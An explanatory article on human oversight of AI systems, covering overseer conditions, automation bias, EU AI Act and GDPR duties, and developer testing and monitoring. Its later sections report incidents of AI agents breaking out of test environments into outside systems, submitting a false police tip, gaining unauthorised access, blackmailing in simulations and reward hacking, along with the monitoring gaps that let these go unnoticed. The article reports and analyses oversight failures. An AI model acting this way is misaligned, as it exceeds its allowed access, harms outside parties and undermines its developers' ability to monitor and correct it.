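# Human oversight of AI systems by developers, users, reviewers and the public

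## What human oversight of an AI system is

Human oversight of an AI system is deliberate monitoring of the system by people who can intervene to prevent or reduce harm. Examples include a radiologist correcting an AI-written report before it reaches the patient's file and an engineer retraining a model whose accuracy has slipped. AI laws and company policies rely heavily on human oversight, usually as a safeguard against problems that technical testing missed. Developers, users, reviewers and the public all take part, but they differ considerably in what they can see and change.

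*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Monitoring means comparing what the system does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Interventions range from correcting one output to redesigning the system. The framework grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers.

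On this account, "deliberate" oversight requires an organisation to name its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure, so an employee who happens to notice an odd result is not yet overseeing anything. It makes sense to count journalists and campaign groups as overseers too, although a strict reading would exclude them because nobody appoints them. They watch AI systems on purpose and sometimes force a change.

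Researchers and officials differ on how much human oversight includes. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues exclude performance monitoring and engineering decisions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, covers only real-time oversight in its briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), because that is the last moment at which a person can stop an output before it takes effect. Gaube and colleagues also include the slower work of analysing a system's behaviour over days or weeks and enforcing legal and contractual duties.

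The wider view seems better because some faults are invisible in a single case. For example, a firm might buy a tool that scores job applicants and marks down anyone with a career gap. A recruiter who read one low score would assume the applicant was weak, but someone who compared several hundred applicants with and without gaps could see the fault.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI from an EU expert group, which the European Commission publishes, name three ways of arranging oversight.

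With a human *in the loop*, the system's output takes effect only after a person approves it, as when a phone suggests a reply to a message and waits for its owner to press "send". With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can step in, as a driver can when a car is keeping its own lane. A human *in command* decides whether to use the system at all, and for what. For example, a head teacher might drop an essay-marking program after one bad term.

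These terms fix where a person stands in the process and nothing more. The phone's owner may press "send" without reading.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From this they derive four conditions, all of which a person in such a position must meet to lower the risk.

The overseer needs *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. The knowledge required may be social as well as technical. A recruiter who sees a score of 41 and no reason for it lacks epistemic access. A recruiter who sees that the reason was a career gap, but doesn't know that such gaps often come from illness or caring for a child, arguably lacks it too.

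*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much an overseer needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas admissions staff using a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the problem to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's corrections by default. If hiring software emails its rejections at midnight and the recruiter opens the file at nine the next morning, the recruiter's "reject" and "accept" buttons are pseudo-options.

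*Self-control* here means that the overseer can choose a course of action and follow it through. Lack of sleep can take this ability away, and so can the job itself. Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A recruiter reading the four-hundredth application of the day is in a similar state.

Finally, the overseer must have *fitting intentions*, meaning they want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides the high rankings of people of colour. In their milder and probably more common example, a recruiter has to guard against unfair hiring scores but also has to invite only the best candidates to interview. Correcting an unfair score means inviting someone who looks weaker on paper, so the recruiter may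 leave the score alone despite understanding the fault and having the power to fix it.

In England in 2020, experts were available to help oversee an exam-grading algorithm but lacked the power to change the grades. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used the algorithm to standardise grades for GCSEs and A-levels, the country's main school exams, based on each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS recounts that Ofqual had an external advisory group with no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the method but met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

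According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three of the four conditions (knowledge, power and self-control) together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A recruiter who can neither see why a score is low nor stop the rejection is therefore ineffective and also not morally responsible for it. A firm that appoints such a recruiter has someone to blame but has not protected anyone. Gaube and colleagues consider this the most critical danger of badly designed oversight because it creates an illusion of control.

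There is a weakness in the scheme, which its authors acknowledge. Words like "sufficient" and "fitting" leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, and an inspector cannot measure them directly. Gaube and colleagues come at the problem from the other end and judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. They describe three levels of ambition:

- *Handover*: the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
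- *Error detection*: the person spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them.
- *Synergy*: the person corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, ideally until the pair does better than either would alone.

### Automation bias and undue distrust

Synergy is hard because people can err in two directions. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational to turn one's attention to other work, so the bias need not come from laziness. If nothing goes wrong for a while, the habit becomes what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Order also matters, since a recruiter who sees the system's score before reading an application is likely to notice whatever fits the score.

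In an example from the EDPS, the Durham Constabulary in England introduced a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, though frequent agreement alone doesn't prove that, since officers would also agree often with a tool that was usually right. Better evidence comes from cases where the machine is wrong and the person follows it anyway, as in a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms less accurately after incorrect AI suggestions.

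When people accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the decision is in effect automatic, even though a human signs it. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS recommends that the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when operators rely heavily on its suggestions.

Undue distrust is the opposite error, in which a person overrides correct outputs because they trust the machine too little or themselves too much. For example, a recruiter who once found a serious mistake in the hiring tool's output may start raising every low score, including that of an applicant for a lorry-driving job who has no licence.

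The EDPS also discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots came to distrust an automatic system that sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The pilots had good reason to distrust the system, but they lacked information about it and the training to override it in an emergency. The case is therefore a better example of the knowledge and power conditions not being met than of undue distrust.

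### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Hiring is one of the high-risk areas, so the applicant-scoring tool would normally qualify. Article 14 (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires providers, broadly the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it in use. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Providers may build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both.

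Article 14(4) lists what the overseers must be in a position to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt.

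For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift that rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The second paragraph of Article 26, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Earlier drafts of the act had this duty in Article 29, so papers from 2023 may cite it under that number.

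The two articles cover two of the four conditions, knowledge and power, fairly well. Sterz and colleagues find little in them about intentions, because the law regulates conduct. They also note that Article 14(4) covers understanding the system's output but not its input. This omission is serious for the hiring tool, because the fault comes from the employment dates on the applicant's CV. Automation bias is the only psychological problem on the list, although exhaustion or low motivation can undermine a check just as much.

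Inspectors have no settled way to test human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether anyone presses it in time requires something closer to an experiment.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties without rewording Articles 14 and 26. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in the act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's summary. For AI inside products already covered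 by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. For some of those products, the Commission may also limit the oversight duties where the product law protects people equally well.

If a system is lawfully on the market before its compliance date, the duties apply to it only after its design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore buy the applicant-scoring tool in 2027, keep the design as it is, and never come under Article 14 or Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

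Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act instead place duties on companies and public bodies.

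Quasi-automation is also a legal problem, because Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A firm might argue that its rejections fall outside the article if a recruiter clicks "approve" on every score.

The article may also change. The European Commission has proposed to stop framing it as a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that objects to the change. An early draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states have agreed on their negotiating position on the wider GDPR revision. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, in The Brussels Times, reported that talks would begin once the European Parliament had settled its own position.

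### Accuracy, rights, accountability and trust

Article 14 is about risks to health, safety and rights. People also hope oversight will bring other benefits, such as better accuracy, clearer accountability and more trust, but one human check may not deliver them all.

Suppose the recruiter corrects clerical errors in the tool's scores, such as a misread degree or a job that appears twice. The scores become more accurate, but every applicant with a career gap still loses points, so the check does nothing for equal treatment. Accuracy and equal treatment can even conflict. If managers at the firm have tended to rate staff with career gaps lower, removing the penalty will make the tool worse at predicting those ratings, even if the ratings were unfair.

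To create accountability, the firm could make the recruiter sign each rejection. Having to answer for every decision may make the recruiter more careful. But if the recruiter also has to file a report for each override and not for each acceptance, agreeing with the tool becomes easier than overriding it. Sterz and colleagues raise the possibility that overseers won't make an override they expect to have trouble justifying.

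Trust is the easiest of the four to obtain without earning it. The firm can announce on its careers page that a person reviews every application, and applicants may feel reassured even if the recruiter has never changed a score. The EDPS warns that both affected people and deployers tend to assume that a human operator will catch whatever goes wrong. Critics of human oversight suspect that it can serve merely to legitimise imperfect systems. Firms could publish how many scores their recruiters changed and how many of those changes were right, which would tell applicants more.

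## The four roles: developer, user, reviewer and public

Most people who could catch a fault in an AI system have one of four roles. *Developers* build, test, monitor and correct the system, and sometimes stop it. *Users* work with the system's output and can accept, change or reject it, as the recruiter does with an applicant's score. *Reviewers*, such as appeal officers, ethics boards and outside evaluators, examine a decision or system that they did not make, because an organisation or a law has given them that job. The *public* includes everyone else who checks from outside: affected people (those about whom someone uses the output), journalists, campaign groups, courts, legislators and regulators.

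The four roles are a working classification with no legal standing. The EU's AI Act divides oversight duties between two organisations, the provider and the deployer, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. A deployer's staff can hold several of the four roles, so the deployer is not counted as a fifth. For example, a firm that buys the hiring tool employs the recruiter, who is a user, and may also employ an appeal officer, who is a reviewer.

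| Role | What they see | When they act | What they can change | What they gain or lose by speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test results, and many real cases if deployers share them | Before release, between versions, or at once in an emergency | The system itself, for everyone | A better product and fewer lawsuits, at the price of delays, lost sales or an awkward paper trail |
| User | One case at a time, often with details the system lacks | While the case is open | The outcome of that case | Little personal gain; an override takes time and may need defending |
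| Reviewer | A disputed case, or the records an organisation hands over | Usually after a decision or at set intervals | One decision, or the whole system if their mandate allows it | Finding faults is their job, but a paid auditor may lose a client |
| Public | Their own outcome, or a pattern pieced together from many people | Usually after the harm | Nothing directly, unless they are a court, legislator or regulator | Possible redress, against the cost, delay and exposure of a dispute |

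The last column is the least certain because incentives vary a lot between workplaces. The other columns show that the same person rarely has both power over the system and knowledge of the case. A developer can change every score the tool will produce but has never met an applicant, while the recruiter can phone an applicant and ask about the missing two years.

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett et al., 2018), a paper on explaining AI outputs, gives a similar list of six roles: creators, operators, executors, decision-subjects, data-subjects and examiners. Operators give the system its input and receive its output, and executors make decisions informed by that output. The user role combines these two, which can hide gaps in what the decision-maker sees. If an assistant runs the hiring tool and passes a shortlist to a manager, the manager makes the decision without seeing who was left off.

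### What each role would notice about career gaps

Suppose several firms use the tool, which scores applicants from 0 to 100 and takes about 15 points off anyone who has been out of work for a year or more. The developer trained it on managers' past ratings of employees, and it learned the penalty from those ratings without anyone writing it as a rule.

To test whether the tool penalises career gaps, the developer could take a few hundred real CVs, shift the dates so that the jobs follow one another without a break, and score them again. If the scores rise by 15 points and nothing else has changed, the gap is the cause. This is a better test than comparing average scores for applicants with and without gaps, because the two groups may differ in other ways. The developer can then retrain the tool or remove employment dates from its input, which fixes the fault for every firm that uses it.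 But someone on the team has to think of career gaps first. A team that tests only for differences by sex and age might miss the penalty, or might find that women score slightly lower without learning why.

The recruiter sees a score of 52, a CV with a two-year gap, and a covering letter in which the applicant explains that she was looking after her father. The recruiter can invite her to interview anyway, which helps one applicant at one firm. After a few months the recruiter may suspect a pattern and tell the developer, but this would be little more than a hunch based on the applications the recruiter happened to read closely.

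An appeal officer can order a new assessment that doesn't use the score and ask the developer for an explanation. However, the officer hears only from people who complain, and a standard rejection email gives an applicant little reason to do so. An outside evaluator could repeat the developer's date-shifting test if the contract gives the evaluator access to the tool.

The applicant knows least about how the tool works, but if she has applied to forty firms and ten of them use it, she has seen its effects across employers, which no recruiter has. She cannot change a score, but she can complain, sue, or talk to a journalist or campaign group that is collecting similar stories.

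A US lawsuit includes a similar allegation. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells hiring software, in 2023, claiming that its software had rejected him between 80 and 100 times. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, the suit now includes a claim that the software filters people out by "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which could affect people with disabilities or illnesses. Workday denies the claims and says that its tools look only at job qualifications. In June 2026 a judge let the claim about gaps proceed, but lawyers at Duane Morris point out that Workday had disputed only whether the plaintiff was allowed to add it. The ruling therefore did not decide whether the software penalises gaps.

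The applicants had also asked for Workday's bias-testing data, but a magistrate judge refused in May 2026. Workday's lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The applicants therefore cannot see tests that might confirm the bias they suspect or clear the company.

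### Making a decision and correcting one

Published classifications divide oversight differently. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) classifies overseers by whether they could have changed the outcome of the initial decision. *First-degree* overseers, such as a judge who weighs a risk score before sentencing, could have. *Second-degree* overseers can only correct a decision after it is made, through reviews, audits and appeals. At Meta, the moderators who decide whether a flagged post stays up are first-degree overseers, and the Oversight Board, which hears appeals, is a second-degree overseer. In 2022 the Board decided to restore a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed.

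Users and reviewers fit this scheme well, but developers do not. Developers choose thresholds, such as how likely fraud must be before a bank's system declines a card payment, so they influence every output. In a fully automated system, theirs may be the only human judgment involved. Laux would still give them oversight duties only case by case, where the user's checks would leave a gap. This could happen if the developer keeps retraining the hiring tool, because the recruiter's experience with last year's version may no longer apply. Laux includes appeals in the scheme but doesn't treat the people who bring them as overseers.

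Both kinds of overseer can fail because they lack competence or have bad incentives, and Laux argues that the remedy depends on the overseer's position. An auditor of a hospital's AI system may need statistics more than a full medical education, whereas a doctor using the system needs medical knowledge and practice with the tool. An auditor who hopes for repeat business may be too lenient with the client. Rotating auditors would weaken that incentive but also give them less experience of the systems they examine.

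Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the idea of causal influence but change what counts as oversight. They define a person as "in the loop" if the process needs that person's contribution. This role is *constitutive*, and they compare it to a gate. A person "on the loop" has a *corrective* role, more like a switch, and can stop or alter a process that otherwise runs by itself. An influential scale of automation places side by side an arrangement where the computer acts if a person approves and one where it acts unless a person vetoes it in time. The two differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the recruiter goes home early, the hiring tool sends no rejections under the approval rule and sends all of them under the veto rule.

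Baum and Laux define oversight as always corrective. An overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and be in a position to do so, to reduce the risks substantially. Under this definition, clicking "approve" on every rejection, as a recruiter may be required to do, isn't enough to make someone an overseer. Three years earlier, Laux had counted this kind of decision-maker as a first-degree overseer. The newer definition is better for finding out whether anyone is really checking, since a compulsory click doesn't show that the recruiter checked anything. The recruiter is a user under either definition, regardless of how well they check.

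An overseer may also do good work without changing anything. If a recruiter carefully reads a sound rejection and lets it stand, the outcome is the same as if nobody had looked, but the recruiter would have stopped an unsound one.

Baum and Laux also sort corrective roles by timing. *Synchronous* oversight can stop an output before it takes effect. A firm that holds its rejections until Friday and checks them before sending them still has synchronous oversight. In *asynchronous* oversight, someone studies past decisions and changes how the system behaves in future. *Anticipatory* oversight sets limits in advance, for instance by barring the tool from using employment dates, and revises them based on what happens.

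The appeal officer, one of the clearest second-degree overseers in Laux's scheme, does not fit neatly into any of these timings. An appeal comes after the rejection has taken effect, but it changes that applicant's outcome rather than the system's future behaviour. Treating the appeal as part of the decision process would solve this, and Baum and Laux accept that their labels depend on where a process is taken to begin and end. But a firm could then describe the same officer in different ways, which makes the labels less useful to an inspector.

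### Single cases and patterns

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers by what people monitor and what they do about it. *Real-time* overseers deal with single outputs. *Systemic* overseers look for patterns across many outputs and change the system or the way people work with it. *Compliance* overseers enforce laws and contracts.

One example is an imaginary hiring system that transcribes recorded video interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their ratings. In the real-time layer, a hiring manager gets warnings about sound quality and likely errors, and can ignore the rating and assess the applicant independently. In the systemic layer, a technician watches a dashboard that tracks ratings for different groups and can stop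 the rating module. Compliance officers judge whether the problems that others report are really fairness issues, suggest fixes, and can also stop the module.

All three layers are supposed to report to one another, but writing the arrangement down exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The dashboard also tracks only the groups that someone chose to compare, so a technician looking at language groups could miss a penalty for career gaps.

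The layers resemble the user, developer and reviewer roles, but they are defined by task rather than employer. The technician could work for the company that built the system or the firm that bought it. The public has no layer because Gaube and colleagues require an organisation to name its overseers. They treat regulators and government as part of the wider management of risk. Affected people mainly supply information, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to demand retraining.

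| Role | Laux | Baum and Laux | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | An overseer in some cases | Corrective when revising a system already in use; the original design falls outside | Mostly systemic |
| User | First-degree | Constitutive if the process needs their approval, corrective if they can only step in | Real-time, if they also have oversight duties |
| Reviewer | Second-degree | Corrective, but appeals fit poorly | Compliance, sometimes systemic |
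| Public | Appeals count, but the people who bring them are not overseers | No separate place | Outside the three layers |

The four roles are cruder than these schemes about timing and causation, but they are more useful for working out who would notice a fault that everyone inside the organisation missed.

### Where the roles blur

Gaube and colleagues define roles by activity, not by individual, so one person can hold two roles. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic system and also corrects it is both doing the task and overseeing it. Baum and Laux see a conflict in combining the two, because someone who has to keep a process moving may lack the distance to question it. A recruiter with twenty vacancies to fill by Friday is in that position. They suggest adding an independent overseer at another level, or designing the system to show where the operator's judgment differs from an independent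 benchmark, but they don't think either removes the conflict.

A person can use a system without overseeing it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the operator and the oversight personnel may be different people. An assistant who reads a system's scores to a manager and has no authority to question the scores is a user in the everyday sense but does not exercise user oversight.

Developers can be users too. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) gives the example of a criminologist who builds a predictive tool and then uses it for research. This person can spot a strange result and repair the tool without anyone independent checking either the result or the repair. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) are a different case because they use AI agents to write software. A programmer who uses another company's agent can reject its code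 but cannot retrain the agent, and is therefore a user of it. The same programmer is the developer of whatever the agent helps to build, such as a hiring tool, and is responsible for testing it.

Some users set rules before an agent starts work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and reading summaries afterwards would be too coarse to protect confidential work. The research leader instead writes down what the agent may do and when it must ask, then inspects the logs and revises the rules. This is user oversight, although it resembles a developer's work, because it changes only one person's agent and not the underlying system.

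A deployer that adapts a bought system is harder to assign to one role. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer can take on a provider's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, by modifying such a system substantially, or by changing another system's intended use so that it becomes high-risk (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 22*). The firm could therefore rebrand the hiring tool and legally become its provider without learning anything more about how it works. Raising the pass mark from 60 to 70 would change who gets an interview, but might not count as a substantial modification. The Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on that term in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Whoever makes a change should test it. If the firm retrains the tool on its own staff records, the original developer may never see the result,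 and the firm has taken on the developer's oversight role whatever its legal title.

The line can also move the other way. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), an earlier ruling in the Workday case accepted that the company could count as its customers' "agent" because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Workday maintains that its customers keep full control of hiring. Which account is right depends partly on how recruiters use the software's output. If an employer lets a tool reject people and nobody checks its decisions, there is no user oversight, and the developer's settings largely determine who gets through.

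Rejected applicants are affected people but usually not users. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) illustrates the distinction with a bank loan. Bank staff operate the risk tool and act on its output, while the applicant is the decision-subject. Earlier borrowers are data-subjects, because the system learned from their repayment records. The hiring tool has data-subjects too. For example, a former employee whose ratings fell after she returned from sick leave might be able to explain where the penalty for gaps came from, if someone told her that her file was in the training data.

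Affected people cannot rely on users to speak for them. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) warns that decision-makers may have no incentive to do so, and that unequal power makes it harder for affected people to contest an outcome. Some people are both users and affected people. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash bears the consequences of a bad answer, but can reject it in a way the job applicant can't.

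Regulators are the hardest to place in one of the four roles. They check from outside, like the rest of the public, but they can examine a particular system as closely as any auditor. *Solving the Black Box Problem* counts them among the examiners. It seems reasonable to keep them in the public role when they make or enforce rules for a whole industry, and to treat an inspector they send to examine one firm's tool as a reviewer. However, "public" then includes both an agency that may be able to demand the developer's test results and an applicant who has only a rejection email.

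## Developer oversight: testing, monitoring and stopping a system

Before releasing an AI system, a developer can test it and decide whether it is ready. After release, the developer can keep logs, monitor the system in use, investigate anything odd, correct faults and, if necessary, shut the system down. The later steps depend on the earlier ones, since a developer cannot investigate an output without a record of it.

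In autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published accounts of faults in their own models, which are some of the most detailed public evidence. The companies chose what to publish, so the accounts are better evidence of how a developer's checks fail than of how often they fail.

### Testing before release

Testers start by choosing a set of cases and a standard that the system has to meet, so they tend to miss whatever they didn't think of.

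The hiring tool's bias against career gaps would help it pass the most obvious test, which is to score a few thousand past applicants whom firms hired and check how well the scores predict the ratings their managers gave them. This is because the managers' ratings share the same bias.

Test conditions also differ from ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained for long tasks. When a limited number of staff used it, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. A staff trial is a sensible step before public release because the developer can end it quickly, but staff at an AI company are unlikely to use a model the way a recruiter or a patient would.

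### The decision to release

Whoever decides whether to release a system has the test results, a list of known faults and usually a launch date. At a small firm, this person may be a product manager with a customer waiting. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The AI Act leaves the formal pre-market assessment of a hiring tool to its provider, without requiring an outside body to take part.

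The main threat to developer oversight is commercial pressure, because the people who can delay a release are also accountable for the lost sales. One remedy is to decide in advance what level of risk will trigger a pause. OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk. In August 2026, the company announced that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached that level in cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the resulting pause as the company's first in response to safety concerns.

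So the threshold seems to have had some effect. But OpenAI also decided whether Astra had reached it, and can change the rule. It was already rewriting the framework that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had good reasons to do so, since most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the risks were still theoretical.

OpenAI has since added reviews at earlier stages. A model now needs one before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue training their most advanced models. OpenAI's goal is for these to become "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use.

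### Logging

Engineers usually decide what to log, often before anyone knows which details will matter. If the hiring tool's developer stores only the scores, nobody can later work out why an applicant got 52. An investigator would also need the CV, the version of the tool and, ideally, the recruiter's final decision.

Keeping thousands of CVs creates a privacy risk, so a developer has good reason to delete them early or remove personal details. But if it removes employment dates, it loses the information it would need to find the penalty for career gaps.

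### Monitoring in use

Automated checks usually do most of the monitoring and alert a person when something looks wrong. Which problems they catch depends on the benchmark they use. If the hiring tool's developer looks only for changes since launch, it will miss the career-gap penalty, because the penalty was already there.

Monitors can also miss a fault because they are switched off. In July 2026, agents running on an OpenAI research model broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as training runs for its most advanced models. The incident began in internal cybersecurity tests where the misbehaviour monitors were off, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language article *OpenAI*.

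OpenAI then extended its monitoring and replayed the recorded activity through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated test environment and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the staff who extended the system already knew about the incident, and a fault that nobody has seen before is harder to detect.

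The new system works in stages. Checks that take little compute screen the model's activity, and more thorough ones examine whatever looks suspicious before a person gets an alert. According to Diario TI, OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the first check did not flag, which gives it some chance of finding misbehaviour that the check misses. The hiring tool's developer could do something similar by having someone read a random sample of rejected applications each month, including those that drew no complaint.

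A case at Anthropic shows how long a fault can go unnoticed without this kind of coverage. On 18 July 2026, during an evaluation, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that, according to the police, Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September. Anthropic told the police in the week of 9 October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

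Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the tip and other unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal. The tip's impact was limited partly because the police department's own safeguards marked it as spam, and it never reached the department's crime centre. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

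A likely reason for the delay appears in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which the company published four weeks before it found the tip. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of the transcripts (the records of what the model did). Sampling works well for common faults, but a company that reviews one transcript in a hundred will probably miss something that happens once.

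### Investigation

An investigation starts with an alert, a complaint from a user or a report from someone outside. The investigators try to reproduce the fault, find its cause and work out how many other cases there are. They also decide whether there is a fault at all, and can get this wrong. Anthropic found that human reviewers had unduly distrusted some correct warnings about flawed training tasks and dismissed them as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer.

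Finding other cases of a known problem can be the hardest part of responding to it. In July 2026 Anthropic learned from OpenAI's disclosure that models could escape a test environment. It began searching its own records on 23 July, found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

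The search had missed a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across them in August while collecting files for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no further incidents as serious as the first four.

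The wider search makes it much less likely that Anthropic overlooked another serious case, though Claude may share some blind spots with the models whose transcripts it read. A rival's announcement prompted the first search, and preparing files for an outsider exposed the gap in it. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

The developer also decides whom to tell about an incident. Since September 2026, any OpenAI employee has been able to flag a suspected incident, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, though complex cases can take longer.

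OpenAI introduced this process after being criticized for what it had not disclosed. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that the company had acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them. Reuters found that OpenAI officials had chosen not to disclose that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site. OpenAI said this was not a security incident, which may be a fair reading of the rules it had written and was using at the time.

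### Correction

The strongest argument for developer oversight is that only the developer can change the model for everyone, while a recruiter using it can correct its mistakes only one applicant at a time.

In Anthropic's tests, earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in simulated workplaces. The Jerusalem Post reported that after Anthropic changed its training data and methods, models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer did this in the tests. No user could have made that change. But it did not prevent other misbehaviour, as Haiku 4.5 also sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

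Developers can also correct a model while they are still training it. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. It took this as a sign of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns rewards in training without properly doing the task. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had taught the habit. By April the company was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them, so it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month. During the pause it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken instructions, and returned them to use only after repairs.

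To find out how much such checks matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model would take potentially harmful actions to complete a task, including attacks on simulated outside systems. The same model before this training and several publicly available Claude models misbehaved less. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that flawed tasks can cause serious misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence of how much harm a small share of such tasks does in an ordinary training run, because the experiment concentrated the worst ones.

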